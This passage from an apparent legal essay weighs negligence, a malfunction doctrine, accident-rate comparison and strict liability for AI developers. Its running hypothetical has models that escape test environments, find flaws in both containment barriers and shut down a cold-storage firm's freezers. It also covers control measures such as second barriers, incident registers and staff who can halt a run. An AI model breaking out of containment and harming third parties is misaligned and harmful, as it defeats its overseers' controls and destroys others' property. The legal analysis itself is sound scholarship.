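*Marsh Wood* shows why plaintiffs may struggle to prove that more testing would have caught a defect. The microscope test destroys the piece it examines, so a manufacturer can test only samples and would need luck to find a few impurities clustered in one tube. The plaintiffs therefore needed evidence that the whole heat was bad. The majority thought their experts had said so, but Rosenberry pointed out that McCaffery had never tested the end of the tube, the only part a manufacturer could have sampled. The cold-storage firm would face the same difficulty if it argued for a more thorough review of the isolation software. A review would probably expose a program that was badly written throughout, but it might well miss one obscure flaw in a good program. The firm has a better chance of proving causation if it argues for an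 alarm or a separate barrier, because neither depends on finding the flaw.

The cost of a precaution includes the losses each time it needlessly interrupts useful work. Suppose a developer halts any test run with unexplained outgoing traffic, and each false alarm costs $50,000 in idle computers and staff time. If the rule prevents $7.5 million of expected harm a year, it is worth having as long as it causes fewer than 150 false alarms a year. At 400 false alarms, it costs $20 million and the Hand formula does not require it. The developer might be able to reduce false alarms by finding their most common innocent causes, so the jury should ask what a sensible version of the rule would have cost.

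Delaying or restricting a new model also harms people who are not in court, such as a patient whose doctor would have used it. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it can take into account the benefits these people would lose. A jury can weigh those benefits only if someone presents evidence of them, which the developer has a strong incentive to do.

### A requirement that a jury can apply

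In *Marsh Wood*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed with the plaintiffs about custom but reversed their judgments and ordered a new trial because a jury question assumed too broad a duty. The trial judge had asked whether the manufacturer was careless about a microscopic inspection "of the tube in question". The experts had said that the manufacturer should run enough tests to know whether a heat of steel was fit for tubes, but nobody had testified that it should inspect each tube. The court said that the question's accuracy was especially important where the evidence of negligence was so close.

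In an AI case, a better question would be whether the developer should have had an independent way of detecting or stopping an escape, and whether that would have saved the stock. Asking whether the developer was careless in failing to find the flaw would be the equivalent mistake.

Courts can often require a process where they cannot choose a number:

| Practice | Hard for a jury to decide | Easier for a jury to decide |
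|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Whether the right factor was 1.5 or 2.5 | Whether the developer allowed for known errors in its tests when it chose its safeguards |
| Study of precursors | How close an earlier escape came to a disaster | Whether anyone investigated that escape before the next similar test |
| Stopping work | Exactly how long a pause should have lasted | Whether someone on duty could halt the run, and whether that person acted on a clear warning |

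Hurwitz and Lu expect AI cases to move toward a process requirement, with lawyers asking whether the company had "a defensible safety process at all" as well as whether it met a particular standard. Such a requirement also partly answers the concern about judges' limited expertise. The judges in *Marsh Wood* didn't need to know how to make steel, only to hear from witnesses who could explain what the test would reveal and an opponent who could expose the weaknesses in that explanation. Relying on experts can still go wrong when both sides' experts are plausible and the jury has no way to choose between them.

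Rapid change in AI is a harder objection to answer. The verdict in *Benavides* came more than six years after the crash. If a test run in 2026 led to a verdict in 2032, developers would learn little from it about the best barrier for the models they were then building. Processes go out of date more slowly than barriers do. Investigating an escape before repeating the test will probably still be sensible in 2032, whatever the models can do.

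### Three developers

Three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, show what the argument would achieve. In each case, a model escapes during a test and its code ruins a cold-storage firm's stock.

Alder uses none of the practices. It tests its models behind one barrier, ignores the errors in its ability tests, never looks into odd events, and lets nobody below the rank of director halt a run. It proves that its competitors do the same. Under *Marsh Wood*, that does not protect Alder if a qualified expert can show that a second barrier was available, affordable and likely to work. The storage firm must still show that the omission caused the loss. If the code reached the freezers 40 seconds after the escape, giving technicians the power to stop the run would probably have made no difference, and the firm's case would depend on the missing barrier.

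Birch's manual requires two barriers, a register of incidents and an immediate halt whenever traffic leaves the test machines. But engineers switched off the second barrier because it slowed their work, the register is empty, and a manager told the technician who noticed the traffic to finish the run. Birch would win if the court asked only whether it had a process, but the jury has to consider what its staff did. Hurwitz and Lu describe a similar problem in *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), where a federal court in Maryland let experts say that a company had promoted its compliance with safety standards without testing whether it complied.

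The Birch case would be harder to judge if the register had 300 entries and staff had closed every one within a day with the words "no impact". Birch would then have followed each step, perhaps without anyone thinking about the answer. A jury can easily see that a process is missing, but it would need expert help to see that staff had followed one without thinking, and the experts might disagree.

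Cedar followed the practices. It built two barriers on unrelated software and fixed the weaknesses that two earlier incidents had revealed. A technician halted the run three minutes after the alarm, but by then the model had found an unknown flaw in each barrier and the stock was lost. On this evidence Cedar should normally win, even though the plaintiff's expert will say that a third barrier would have held. The storage firm, which did nothing wrong either, must bear the loss or claim on its own insurance. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable is objecting to negligence law, and would do better to argue for strict liability than to keep adding to the list of precautions.

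### Tests that need no borrowed practice

Three scholars have proposed tests that would spare the plaintiff from arguing about other industries. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer breach from a plain malfunction. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would compare accident rates. Gabriel Weil would make the developers of advanced AI strictly liable. If the plaintiff can prove causation, the likely results are:

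| Test | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed practice as evidence | Probably liable | Probably liable | Probably not liable |
| Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine | Goes to the jury | Goes to the jury | Goes to the jury, with a good defence |
| Diamantis's comparison of rates | Depends on its accident rate | Depends on its accident rate | Depends on its accident rate |
| Weil's strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |

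The malfunction doctrine changes how a plaintiff proves her case but not the standard of care. Many courts already use a similar rule for defective products. Ramakrishnan would apply it when a model behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional tort, or when it clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect. Breaking out of a test environment and shutting down a stranger's freezers should qualify. The storage firm could then reach the jury without an expert on reactors, and the developer would have to explain its conduct, which Cedar would do by producing its records. The practices borrowed from other industries would still matter, but mainly as evidence that careful defendants could use.

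This is the most useful of the alternatives for the cold-storage firm, which cannot easily find out what happened inside the company. It is less useful to someone whose injury does not resemble obvious wrongdoing. If a model gives a plausible but mistaken answer about a rare drug interaction, the parties may disagree about whether it malfunctioned at all, and the plaintiff would again have to prove what a careful developer does.

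Diamantis raises a different problem, that courts have no suitable benchmark for an AI system. Human performance is too low a standard for tasks that AI does better, and there may be too few similar systems to provide an average. He would therefore call a system negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, engaged in the same type of conduct.

Suppose that human drivers cover 90 million miles and injure 90 people, while AI systems cover 10 million miles and injure 5. The combined rate is 0.95 injuries per million miles, so an AI system with a rate of 0.7 passes. Some years later, AI systems cover 90 million miles at their old rate and injure 45 people, while human drivers cover 10 million and injure 10. The combined rate has fallen to 0.55, so the system with a rate of 0.7 now fails, though it has not changed. Diamantis considers it an advantage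 that the standard becomes stricter in this way. Diamantis also favors the standard because it provides a baseline when few algorithms exist and encourages companies to release the systems that make people safer.

His test suits driving, where millions of similar trips produce a reliable rate. It is a poor fit for escapes from test environments, because no human activity is closely comparable and the events are too rare. If the whole industry has had 2 escapes in 10,000 test runs, a developer of exactly average safety that carries out 1,000 runs has an 18 per cent chance of at least one escape. A single escape would give that developer a rate five times the average, so Cedar could be found negligent through bad luck alone. Evidence about Cedar's precautions would be more informative than its accident rate.

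In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil proposes combining strict liability with punitive damages, so courts would not need to define what a careful developer does. A company that must pay for every escape has a reason to adopt any practice that costs less than the harm it prevents, including one that no court has considered. Alder would have to compare the price of a second barrier with its expected liability, and the storage firm would recover its loss from Cedar too.

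The punitive damages are meant to deal with catastrophes too large for a developer to pay for. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 escapes like the cold-storage one would do $1 trillion of damage. The unpaid harm then averages $100 million per escape, and a court could add roughly that amount to the price of the spoiled stock. Weil's approach avoids the argument about reasonable care, but to set the award, the court would still have to guess how close a small accident came to a disaster. The NRC's analysts make that calculation with far better models.

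Strict liability can also discourage useful products. Ramakrishnan objects that developers do not collect all the benefits their models bring to other people. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $50 million, give the public another $100 million in benefits it does not pay for, and cause $70 million of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Society would gain $80 million from the release, but a strictly liable developer would lose $20 million and so would not release the model. Under negligence law, a careful developer would release it.

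The comparison reverses if the unpaid benefit is only $10 million. The release then costs society a net $10 million, but negligence law would still let a careful developer go ahead. Judges choosing between the two rules would therefore need a rough estimate of how much AI models benefit people who never pay for them, which is at least as hard to measure as the risk of an escape.
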